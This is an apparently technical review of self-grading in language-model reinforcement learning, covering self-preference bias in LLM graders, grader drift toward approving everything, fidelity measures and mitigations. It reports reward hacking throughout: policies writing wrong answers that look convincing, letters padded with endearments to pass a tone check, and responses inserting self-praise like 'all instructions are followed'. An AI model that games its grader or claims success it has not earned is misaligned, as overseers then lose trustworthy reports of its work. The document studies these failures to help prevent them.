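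The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a grader wrongly passes its own failures, divided by its average rate for unrelated models, which excludes models from its own family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the grader is stricter with its own text. For example, suppose a model's own letters fail 40 criteria and it wrongly passes 12 of them (30%). It also wrongly passes 10 of 50 failures by one unrelated model (20%) and 5 of 50 by another (10%). Those two rates average 15%, so the ratio is 2.

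Pombal and colleagues had 12 models respond to prompts from three benchmarks and grade all the responses, including their own. For IFEval, code determined the correct verdicts. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test, which the researchers could check by running the program. For HealthBench, they used the majority vote of five of the graders as the reference instead of the physicians' verdicts. The table gives each ratio with its 95% interval.

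| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
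| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
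| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

Only some graders favoured their own text. Eight clearly favoured their own programs on LiveCodeBench. On HealthBench, six favoured their own responses, but four clearly graded their own more harshly. On IFEval the bias was statistically clear for only two graders, partly because there were so few failures. GPT-5's responses failed only 32 of the IFEval criteria, and GPT-5 wrongly passed seven of those when grading itself.

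A grader can have a ratio near 1 and still be inaccurate. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of the 143 criteria that its own responses failed, and about 96% of other models' failures. It hardly favoured itself because it passed almost everything. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20 because it passed only 1.9% of the failing programs written by unrelated models, but 38% of its own.

Some of that difference arises because a strong programmer's bugs are harder to find. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other fairly strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's, depending on the other model.

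On HealthBench, the researchers also measured how much the bias changes a model's final score out of 100. They took the difference between a grader's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the grader's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Other graders also overrated Gemma 3 4B, some by 4 or 5 points, so self-preference doesn't account for all of the 10.9 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B showed no clear effect, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by about 2 points.

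The HealthBench figures depend on which models' votes make up the reference. It included votes from each grader's own model family, which tends to hide bias shared within the family. When Pombal and colleagues left out those votes, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

### Criteria, prompts and panels

Pombal and colleagues report that graders on HealthBench favour their own text more on communication than on accuracy, and comparatively little on instruction-following. HealthBench sorts its criteria both by the theme of the conversation and by the quality each criterion assesses. The communication result is about the theme, so it is unclear how far it applies to a criterion about tone. In conversations with that theme, having written the response raised a grader's odds of overrating it 6.5 times as much as it did in conversations with no theme label,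 with an interval from about 1.1 to 38.

Communication quality, the category closest to tone, showed no such effect. The effect of being the author was 0.97 times as large for communication quality as for accuracy, and 0.95 times as large for instruction-following. Both differences could be due to chance. Bias was slightly higher, by a factor of 1.08, on criteria that describe a fault and subtract points.

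On IFEval, models showed slightly more self-preference when they graded one criterion at a time than when they graded them all in one call. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to explain away a failure. But Pan and colleagues found that separate grading was more accurate, so a small increase in bias may be worth accepting. Comparing two responses directly produced much more self-preference than either method.

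Studies disagree on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that long reasoning made graders less likely to prefer their own wrong answers on mathematics, factual questions and code. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.84 at its default setting to 0.92 with reasoning at any level, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high, a difference well within the margin of error. A grader's accuracy and ratio can both rise if it improves more at finding other models' mistakes than at finding its own.

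Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each of the five families and graded by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the vote clearly reduced self-preference for four of the five models, and the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be sure of. A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the panel makes, and even models from different families tended to pass the same failing answers.

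### Why models miss their own mistakes

Much of what researchers have called self-preference may just reflect how hard the questions are. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure which answer is right, so it may pick its own wrong answer without favouring it for being its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the grader's inferior response with an inferior response from another model. On general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior responses a 37.6% chance of being the better of the two and other models' about 33%, so only the difference of 4.9 points counts as self-preference.

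Across tasks including mathematics, code, translation and general requests, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the bias measured by earlier methods. A smaller bias remained on several tasks, including instruction-following. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this remaining bias for some models and increased it for others. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares a grader's own failures with other models' failures, so this objection applies less to it, although the two sets of failures may differ in difficulty.

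Self-recognition is one explanation for the remaining bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), where they trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries and found that self-preference rose in line with recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked nine models whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the models recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

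Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce graders' bias towards their own text by disguising who wrote it. Each grader chose between its own answer to a reading-comprehension question and another model's, both with explanations. Replacing just two words of the grader's answer with synonyms made the grader less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The researchers then had the grader rewrite the other model's answer so that both were in the grader's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew, because the graders were now choosing the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can come from shared beliefs as well as style, and that removing it completely would mean separating a model's verdicts from what it believes to be correct.

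A model may also favour text with familiar wording, where it can easily predict each next word, whoever wrote it. This does not seem to explain all of the bias on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was still 1.48 when Pombal and colleagues compared responses within the most predictable quarter. The same comparison gave 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own programs to 5.32 for the longest on LiveCodeBench, and from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench. Longer responses are probably harder to check, which is a concern when self-graded training makes responses longer, as it did for Ye and colleagues.

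A grading prompt can also create bias by naming the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events or settings, from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then scored the choices out of seven. Without labels, the eight models that made meaningful distinctions between the choices showed no self-preference overall after the researchers adjusted for quality. But the label "your own selection" produced scores about 0.4 points higher than the label "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

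A self-grading prompt is therefore safer if it doesn't mention authorship. Dash and colleagues' prompt, which attributes the response to "an AI Assistant", comes close. If every letter in a group had the same label, most of the label's effect would cancel out, but it could still make some borderline letters pass.

### When every response is the model's own

When a model grades only its own letters, a bonus for all its own text would go to every letter in the group and largely cancel out. The harm comes from leniency towards the model's habitual failings, because those failings vary from letter to letter.

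Suppose three of four letters contain stiff phrases that the model classes as kind, and the fourth is plain and affectionate. An accurate grader would pass only the fourth on warmth, and training would make letters like it more likely. A grader that can't detect stiffness would pass all four, so the affectionate letter would gain nothing on the one criterion where it is better. If the grader also favours the phrases it tends to write, it may fail the affectionate letter, and training would then make those phrases even more common.

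Hiding which model wrote an answer is unlikely to solve this problem. The model writes the stiff phrases because it classes them as warm, and it grades by the same standard. Using a more capable model doesn't necessarily solve it either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that did better on a task also graded it more accurately, but on mathematics and factual questions they were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. On mathematics problems where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and another model was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time.

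Accuracy on other models' text can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will grade itself. GPT-5 marked 1.9% of failed tests as passed when grading unrelated models' programs, but 38% when grading its own, and the second figure is the relevant one for self-graded training. None of these studies measured the equivalent for warmth or theme. That would require comparing a model's verdicts on its own letters with a trusted grader's, and repeating the comparison as training changes both the letters and the verdicts. This is the idea behind self-reward fidelity.

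## How the grader drifts towards approval when it shares weights with the policy

A frozen grader makes the same kinds of mistake throughout training, so researchers only need to measure them once. When a model grades itself, every update to its writing can also change its verdicts. They could become stricter or more lenient, but training favors leniency because approving more answers produces a higher reward.

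### Two ways to raise the reward

Suppose the policy writes a warm refund letter 40% of the time and a cold one 60%. The grader passes 90% of the warm letters and 30% of the cold ones, so the average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the policy learns to write warm letters 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.66. It also rises to 0.66 if the policy stays the same and the grader starts passing half of the cold letters, but then the letters are no better.

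Leniency can also raise the reward further than writing warmer letters can. With this grader, a policy that wrote only warm letters would average 0.9. A grader that passed everything would give an average of 1 whatever the policy wrote.

The general result takes two lines. Let π(y) be the probability of response y and R(y) its reward, both of which depend on the model's weights. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible responses. The product rule gives its gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest:

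∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

E is the average over the responses the policy writes, and the second line uses ∇π = π ∇log π. The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second term raises the grader's scores for the same responses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same two-term gradient in *REAL* to train models as graders, and note that the usual reinforcement learning formula assumes the second term is zero. In their method the second term is useful because the reward depends on how close the model's score is to a known correct score. If the model gives 5 to a response that deserves 2, the second term lowers the score. When a self-grading model has no correct scores to compare against, the second term can only push its scores up.

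A program can apply the second term without computing ∇R directly. When the verdict is a single word, R(y) is the probability of "yes", and its gradient is the average of d ∇log P(d), where d is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This is an ordinary reinforcement learning update that treats the verdict as part of the policy's output and rewards each "yes".

A training program could easily push the grader towards approval by accident if it joined each letter to its verdict and applied the letter's advantage to the whole text. Training would then make the "yes" after a passing letter more likely, because that letter has a positive advantage, and the "no" after a failing letter less likely, because its advantage is negative.

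Grades in the meta-rewarding experiments similarly rose gradually towards the maximum once the model trained on the judgements it had preferred.

### Training only the responses

The usual way to avoid this pressure is to compute the rewards first and treat them as constants during the update, which removes the second term. In the objective that Ye and colleagues used, for example, the sum covers only the response tokens, and the verdicts enter as fixed scores. DPO on stored pairs of responses also leaves out the second term.

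The grader can still change, because it uses the weights that the update has just altered. Zhu and colleagues analyse one such step. Let g be the gradient of a loss for poor answers, and h the gradient of a loss for verdicts that disagree with a trusted grader. A small step of size η that reduces the first loss changes the second by about:

−η (g · h)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, g · h is positive and learning to answer better also improves the grading. If they point in opposing directions, g · h is negative and the same training step makes the grading worse. Wrong grades can corrupt g so that it points against h, although Zhu and colleagues stress that unreliable grades don't always do this.

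This analysis covers a single small step on a fixed batch of responses, so it doesn't prove that training will collapse over many steps. It also doesn't show that the grader is more likely to drift towards approval than away from it. When rewards are constants, drift is a side effect of learning to write, and it could make the grader harsher.

But a side effect can still reinforce itself. As training makes wrongly approved office phrases more common, the model may start to treat them as a normal way of being kind and approve even more of them in the next round.

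### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B on its own verdicts without any safeguards, using constraints that code can check. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. They concluded from this combination that the grader had come to approve nearly every response on every criterion, a failure they call always-yes collapse.

The collapse may not have come from shared weights alone. Dash and colleagues describe the two roles as "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which suggests that training also rewarded the verdicts. If so, the update would have followed the second term directly. But they don't specify which tokens the update covered in this run, and the phrase could mean only that both roles used the same changing weights.

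The general argument that nothing in the objective favours better responses over more lenient verdicts holds for the full gradient. It is weaker if the program treats rewards as constants, because the update then has no term that directly favours leniency.

Their other reason for expecting collapse, which applies in both cases, is that a model may be overconfident about the responses it produces most readily, because the grader and the policy start with the same tendencies.

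In a separate run, a frozen copy of the starting model graded the responses, and the IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost exactly what it was at the start. The starting model's verdicts were evidently too poor for the policy to learn anything about these constraints from them. Most of the damage seems to have come from letting the grader change, but the runs had different lengths, so this comparison is only rough.

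### Why learning stops

Once the grader approves every letter, all the letters in a group score 1. The group average is then also 1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. DPO stops learning too, since letters with tied scores don't form a preference pair.

The second term fades as well. If P is the probability of a "yes", the slope of P with respect to its log-odds is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. The pressure towards approval therefore almost disappears as P nears 1, but nothing in the reward would lower P again.

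This explains why a collapsed model stops improving, but not why Command R7B lost 19 points. A model that receives no updates should keep its abilities, so the drop probably happened earlier, while some verdicts were still "no".

One possible cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If seven letters get full marks and one mistaken "no" lowers the eighth letter's score, the seven have advantages of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65, however small the difference in reward. As the grader stops giving real failures a "no", more of these large penalties may fall on letters at random. Another possible cause is that training the verdicts changed weights the model also needed for writing. Dash and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

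### A similar collapse without a grader

Collapse can also happen when the model is never trained on verdicts. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studied a simpler form of self-reward on problems with checkable answers. The model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. This often helps at first. Later, the reward approaches 1 while accuracy falls, in some cases until the model gives the same answer to every problem.

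Ding traces this to the weights that the problems share. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects all of them, and λ sets how much the shared part counts. With N problems, each uᵢ gets 1/N of the training signal, while v gets the signal from every problem. If different problems favour different answers, their effects on v initially cancel out. But a small random shift in v grows while the model is undecided on most problems. With three answers per problem, "undecided" means the favoured answer has a probability below about 79%.

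The model eventually settles on an answer to each problem, which stops the shared push from growing. This takes longer with a larger training set, so the push has more time to take over. This fits earlier findings, cited by Ding, that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable while training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

Ding tested the explanation in a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory's predictions ranked individual runs by risk reasonably well but underestimated how often they would collapse.

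In self-grading, the counterpart of v could be a general tendency to pass answers. One change in the weights might raise the pass rate for tone, theme and reading level together, whereas learning to tell a warm letter from a stiff one takes more specific changes. This is only an analogy, since Ding didn't study models that grade against criteria.

### Measuring the drift

Zhu and colleagues define self-reward fidelity to track how reliable a model's grades are during training. If the trusted grader's score and the model's own score both lie between 0 and 1, fidelity is the average of:

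1 − |trusted score − own score|

For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the trusted grader and the policy agree. If they give the same verdict on warmth for 70 of 100 refund letters, fidelity is 70%. The policy must have written the letters with its current weights, because the grades on those letters will train it next.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to answer safely. The model wrote five answers to each question and judged whether each was safe, and DPO then trained it on the resulting pairs for three rounds. GPT-5 was the trusted grader. Grading safety takes judgement, which makes it more like grading tone than like counting words, but the model gave each answer a single verdict instead of grading it against a checklist.

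To find out how much fidelity matters, Zhu and colleagues flipped a set share of the first-round grades that agreed with GPT-5. They left the grades in later rounds alone. They measured quality as the share of answers that GPT-5 judged safe, which was 89.9% at the start.

With no flipped grades, fidelity started at 84.8% and quality rose by 2.3 points over the three rounds. The table shows the results with some grades flipped. Its last two columns cover only the change after the first round, when the model either kept grading itself or used a frozen copy of the original grader.

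| Correct grades flipped | Initial fidelity | Quality, all three rounds | After round one, self-grading | After round one, frozen grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The two versions shared the same first update, so the last two columns separate the immediate harm of bad grades from the harm that builds up later. The first update lowered the score by only about half a point, to 72.1%. Nearly all the damage under self-grading came in the next two rounds, after the flipping had stopped.

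This is the clearest evidence that a changing grader can make its own errors worse. Collapse also doesn't require training on the verdicts, because DPO trained the model only on answers. But when 80% of the correct grades were replaced with wrong ones, even the frozen-grader version lost about 29 points in the first update and another six afterwards, so freezing the grader doesn't prevent losses when the grades are very bad.

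Self-grading did slightly better than the frozen grader when the initial grades were good. With no flipped grades, quality reached 92.2% with self-grading and 91.5% with the frozen grader. When Zhu and colleagues instead corrected some of the model's mistaken grades, self-grading raised quality to as much as 95.6%.

### The threshold moves

In these runs, the threshold between improvement and decline was an initial fidelity of roughly 80%, but that isn't a general safety limit. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8%, and its quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any flipped grades. It improved consistently, for one or two rounds, only when the researchers corrected enough grades to raise its initial fidelity above about 77%.

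Zhu and colleagues therefore describe a transition region that depends on the model and the task. They also trained models on general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and reasoning questions from ARC. Adversarial tests on all three tasks led to further collapses, and some models were much more fragile than others.

Checking fidelity takes few trusted labels. For the 8-billion-parameter model after three ordinary rounds, fidelity was 91.1% on the full evaluation. Estimates from 32 labelled answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which fell to 1.1 with 256 labels. An estimate from 32 labels is precise enough to detect a large decline, but would often miss a drop of two or three points.

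### What fidelity can hide

A grader that approves every answer can still have a high fidelity score. It agrees with the trusted grader on every good answer and disagrees on every bad one, so its fidelity equals the share of good answers. Before training, 89.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were safe, so a grader that called them all safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the model's actual 84.8%. That grader would have been useless for training because every answer would have tied.

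This makes some of the later figures harder to interpret. After three ordinary rounds of self-grading on the safety task, fidelity was close to quality in models that had improved and in one that had collapsed:

| Model | Quality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4% | 44.4% |

One would expect these figures if all three models had come to approve nearly everything. They don't prove it, because other combinations of verdicts could give the same numbers, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the verdict was yes. With the frozen grader, the 8-billion-parameter Llama ended with quality at 91.5% and fidelity still at 84.8%, so the two didn't converge there.

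The pattern didn't appear on every task. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B finished ordinary training with 69.6% of its answers correct and a fidelity of 91.0%. A model that approved every answer would have had a fidelity of only 69.6%, so Qwen3-4B must still have been rejecting most of its wrong answers.

Macro F1, which Ye and colleagues used to compare a grader with physicians, gives a lower score than fidelity to a grader that passes every response. If 90% of the responses meet a criterion, such a grader has a fidelity of 90% but a macro F1 of only 0.47. For the refund letter, the simplest extra check would be to record how often letters pass each criterion. If 99% of letters started passing on warmth while a trusted grader still failed a third of them, the problem would be obvious.

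### Why some runs hold up

Self-grading didn't collapse when Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on medical questions. The model improved over a run about three times as long as the one in which Command R7B lost 19 points. The runs differ in several ways:

| | Dash | Zhu | Ye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 7 billion | 3–8 billion | 32 billion |
| Task | Constraints that code can check | Mainly safety | Medical questions |
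| Basis for grading | Checklist by DeepSeek-R1 | One verdict per answer | Criteria by physicians |
| Text trained | Responses and possibly verdicts | Responses | Responses |
| Result without safeguards | Collapse | Improvement or collapse, depending on the model and initial fidelity | Improvement |

The simplest explanation for the difference between the first and last columns is the text the models were trained on. If the update rewarded Command R7B's "yes" verdicts, it pushed the grader directly towards approval, and nothing in the medical experiment did that. But the models in the middle column were trained only on responses, and some of them still collapsed. Leaving verdicts out of the update may therefore remove one cause of drift, but it isn't enough by itself.

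The quality of the starting grader may matter more. Dash's and Ye's groups both tested a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. In the medical experiment, the frozen copy accounted for most of the improvement, so the model's grades were useful from the start, but Command R7B gained nothing from its frozen copy. These results fit the finding that self-grading needs reasonably good grades at the start, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

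Model size could be part of the reason, since larger models tended to grade more accurately on the medical criteria. The smaller Qwen3-8B crashed by repeating itself, and it was also training on GPT-4.1's verdicts, so its crash isn't clear evidence of a grader becoming too lenient.

The physicians' negative criteria may also have helped. On the question about tetanus boosters, a grader that answered "yes" to every criterion would give a score of 0, whereas on Dash and colleagues' checklist, where "yes" is always the good answer, it would give full marks. Negative criteria stop blanket approval from being mistaken for success, though they don't prevent every response from getting the same score.

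A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't explain the difference, because neither the Command R7B run nor the medical run used one.

The medical experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the grader drifted. Ye and colleagues measured its agreement with physicians on responses the physicians had already judged, not on the longer ones the policy was writing by the end of training. The grader could have become more lenient towards its own new responses without that test detecting it. GPT-4.1's rising scores rule out a collapse in answer quality, but not a milder drift.

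No experiment has isolated any of these differences. A useful first test would be to repeat the Command R7B run twice, once training only on the responses and once training on the verdicts as well. If only the second run collapsed, training on the verdicts would be the likely cause. If both collapsed, the starting grader or the task would be a more likely cause.

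## Responses that win the grade without meeting the constraint

A policy can learn to exploit its grader's mistakes even if the grader never changes. Consider this reply to the refund instruction:

> Dearest, sweetest Tom, I am writing you this warm letter as your friend of many years. We do not give refunds for damaged nets. Please see the terms on your receipt. With all my love and the warmest of hugs, Anna

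A letter that is supposed to be warm and about friendship can describe itself as warm, surround a cold refusal with endearments and mention the friendship once. A grader that checks for affectionate words would pass it on tone, and one that checks for a mention of friendship would pass it on theme. If such letters earn full marks, training makes them more common and the reward rises without the letters getting any warmer, which is called reward hacking.

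### Mathematics answers that became more convincing

The most detailed measurement of this problem under self-grading comes from school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, using word problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged whether each was correct, without seeing the right answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected, in two rounds of 128 problems each.

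To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the model's long reasoning and asked only for a final answer with brief working. A program compared the answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not show the model the results or use them in training. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the model passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

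A more lenient grader could have produced the same rise, so Zhou also graded the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. On 128 of the test problems, that copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed had tidy working and bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before, which rules out padding as the reason. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the model accepted, accuracy rose by about three points and the grader's overestimate stayed almost the same.

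The pass rate p depends on three quantities: the accuracy a, the false-positive rate f, and the share m of correct answers that the grader rejects:

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Before training, correct answers contributed about 20 percentage points to the pass rate and wrong ones about 52. Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

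The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. This limit is simple arithmetic and holds for any grader, so what matters is how close training came to it:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, brief working | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
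| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The limits in the table use the starting accuracy, so they apply only if training doesn't lower it. The negative figure means the grader passed fewer answers than were correct.

Low accuracy allows hacking but doesn't guarantee it. When Llama-3.1-8B graded itself, the gap was smaller, probably because it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. With Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two, although all five started from the same model, with about 24% accuracy.

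For the refund letter, faking a criterion can raise its pass rate by at most the share of letters that fail it. If nine letters in ten are already warm, fake warmth can add at most ten points to the pass rate for tone. If the policy rarely writes simply enough for a ten-year-old, letters that merely look simple can raise the pass rate for that criterion much more.

### Other models make the same mistakes

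Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them before training and 57% afterwards, while Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% before and 92% afterwards. Zhou then formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, compared with the roughly 47% expected if the graders' mistakes had been independent. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65%.

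Training the policy on the panel's verdicts didn't solve the problem. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. A larger Qwen model outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had evidently learned to make wrong answers look right to language models in general. It is unknown whether polite office phrases would fool graders from several families in the same way.

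### Making the grader answer first

Zhou first told the grader to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but the grader still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then tried a stricter procedure, in which the grader could see the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. With this procedure, the grader accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

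A grader that solves the problems independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When the prompt merely told the grader to work independently, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

Hiding the policy's answer until the grader had solved the problem itself worked equally well, and the grader still accepted 97% of correct answers. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The method prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

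Having the grader answer first only works if it can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each and picking one that the grader approved. Answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter grader's overestimate of the chosen programs from 37.8 points to 22.7. With a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate grew from 58.8 points to 63.7. Extra reasoning may also explain part of the benefit. In the Gemma experiments, for example, the grader that answered first could write 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary grader.

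This seems hard to apply to tone, because there is no single correct letter to match. A grader could write its own warm refusal first, but a good letter from the policy might not share a sentence with it, so comparing the two would again require a judgement about warmth. Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work and suggests that the grader might commit to a set of criteria instead. Fixing the criteria in advance would stop the grader from adjusting them to suit a letter, but the grader would still have to decide whether the letter met them.

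Hiding the instruction instead of the letter from the grader might work better. The grader would describe the letter's tone and main theme without knowing what the sender had asked for, and a second step would compare that description with the instruction. The grader would probably describe Anna's letter to "dearest, sweetest Tom" as a notice about refunds, not a letter about a long friendship. Zhou didn't test this, and it has an obvious weakness, since the policy can reveal the requested tone by writing that the letter is warm. Zhou's method also relies on the grader and the policy making mostly different mistakes, which is unlikely when the same model writes the letter and grades it by its own idea of warmth.

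### Responses that praise themselves

Policies can learn to claim success in their responses. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on complex instructions, with a separate grader judging the responses. Early in the project, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed", and the grader gave it credit for them. The test instructions combine constraints on tone and style with others on format, length and spelling, so this is some of the closest evidence to the refund letter.

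He and colleagues made two changes. They trained the grader, also a Llama 4 Maverick model, on verdicts from human experts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every checklist, requiring that the response contain no oddities such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence not be cut off. They report that the extra criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples and don't give a rate of self-praise before and after.

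When trained with a reward only for complete success, the model met every criterion on 58.1% of the test instructions, compared with 51.4% before training. The figure was 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. This fits the worry that partial credit rewards incomplete responses, although a test that counts only complete success favours the stricter reward.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports self-praise by a model trained to predict what a computer system would display after a command. A language model scored the predictions on five qualities. The trained model started to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat terms from the grader's prompt.

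The team used three remedies. They took about a tenth of the reward from checks written in code, told the grader to require an exact match wherever the output had only one correct value, and used a program to pass the grader only the prediction, without the surrounding reasoning. The third would remove a note added after the refund letter to say how warm it is, but would leave the words "this warm letter" in the letter itself. The team doesn't report how much each remedy helped.

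It is usually hard to tell which of a grader's weaknesses a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known weaknesses. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as an external grader and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself or a blessing. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to increase its bonus at the expense of the task.

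On general instructions, the policy started exploiting the bonus for self-praise after 478 steps. It then scored 23.7% on IFBench, a test of constraints that code can check, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3% and the untrained model scored 31.7%. The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on general instructions, but it started exploiting that bonus on medical questions after 68 steps.

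Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each feature appeared in good responses early in training. If a feature tends to appear in good responses, training makes both more common, and the policy finds the bonus sooner. This is a problem for tone because endearments are common in letters that really are warm, so a policy would probably discover their value early. Few good letters describe themselves as warm, so it would probably discover the value of that feature later.

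### When the checklist leaves something out

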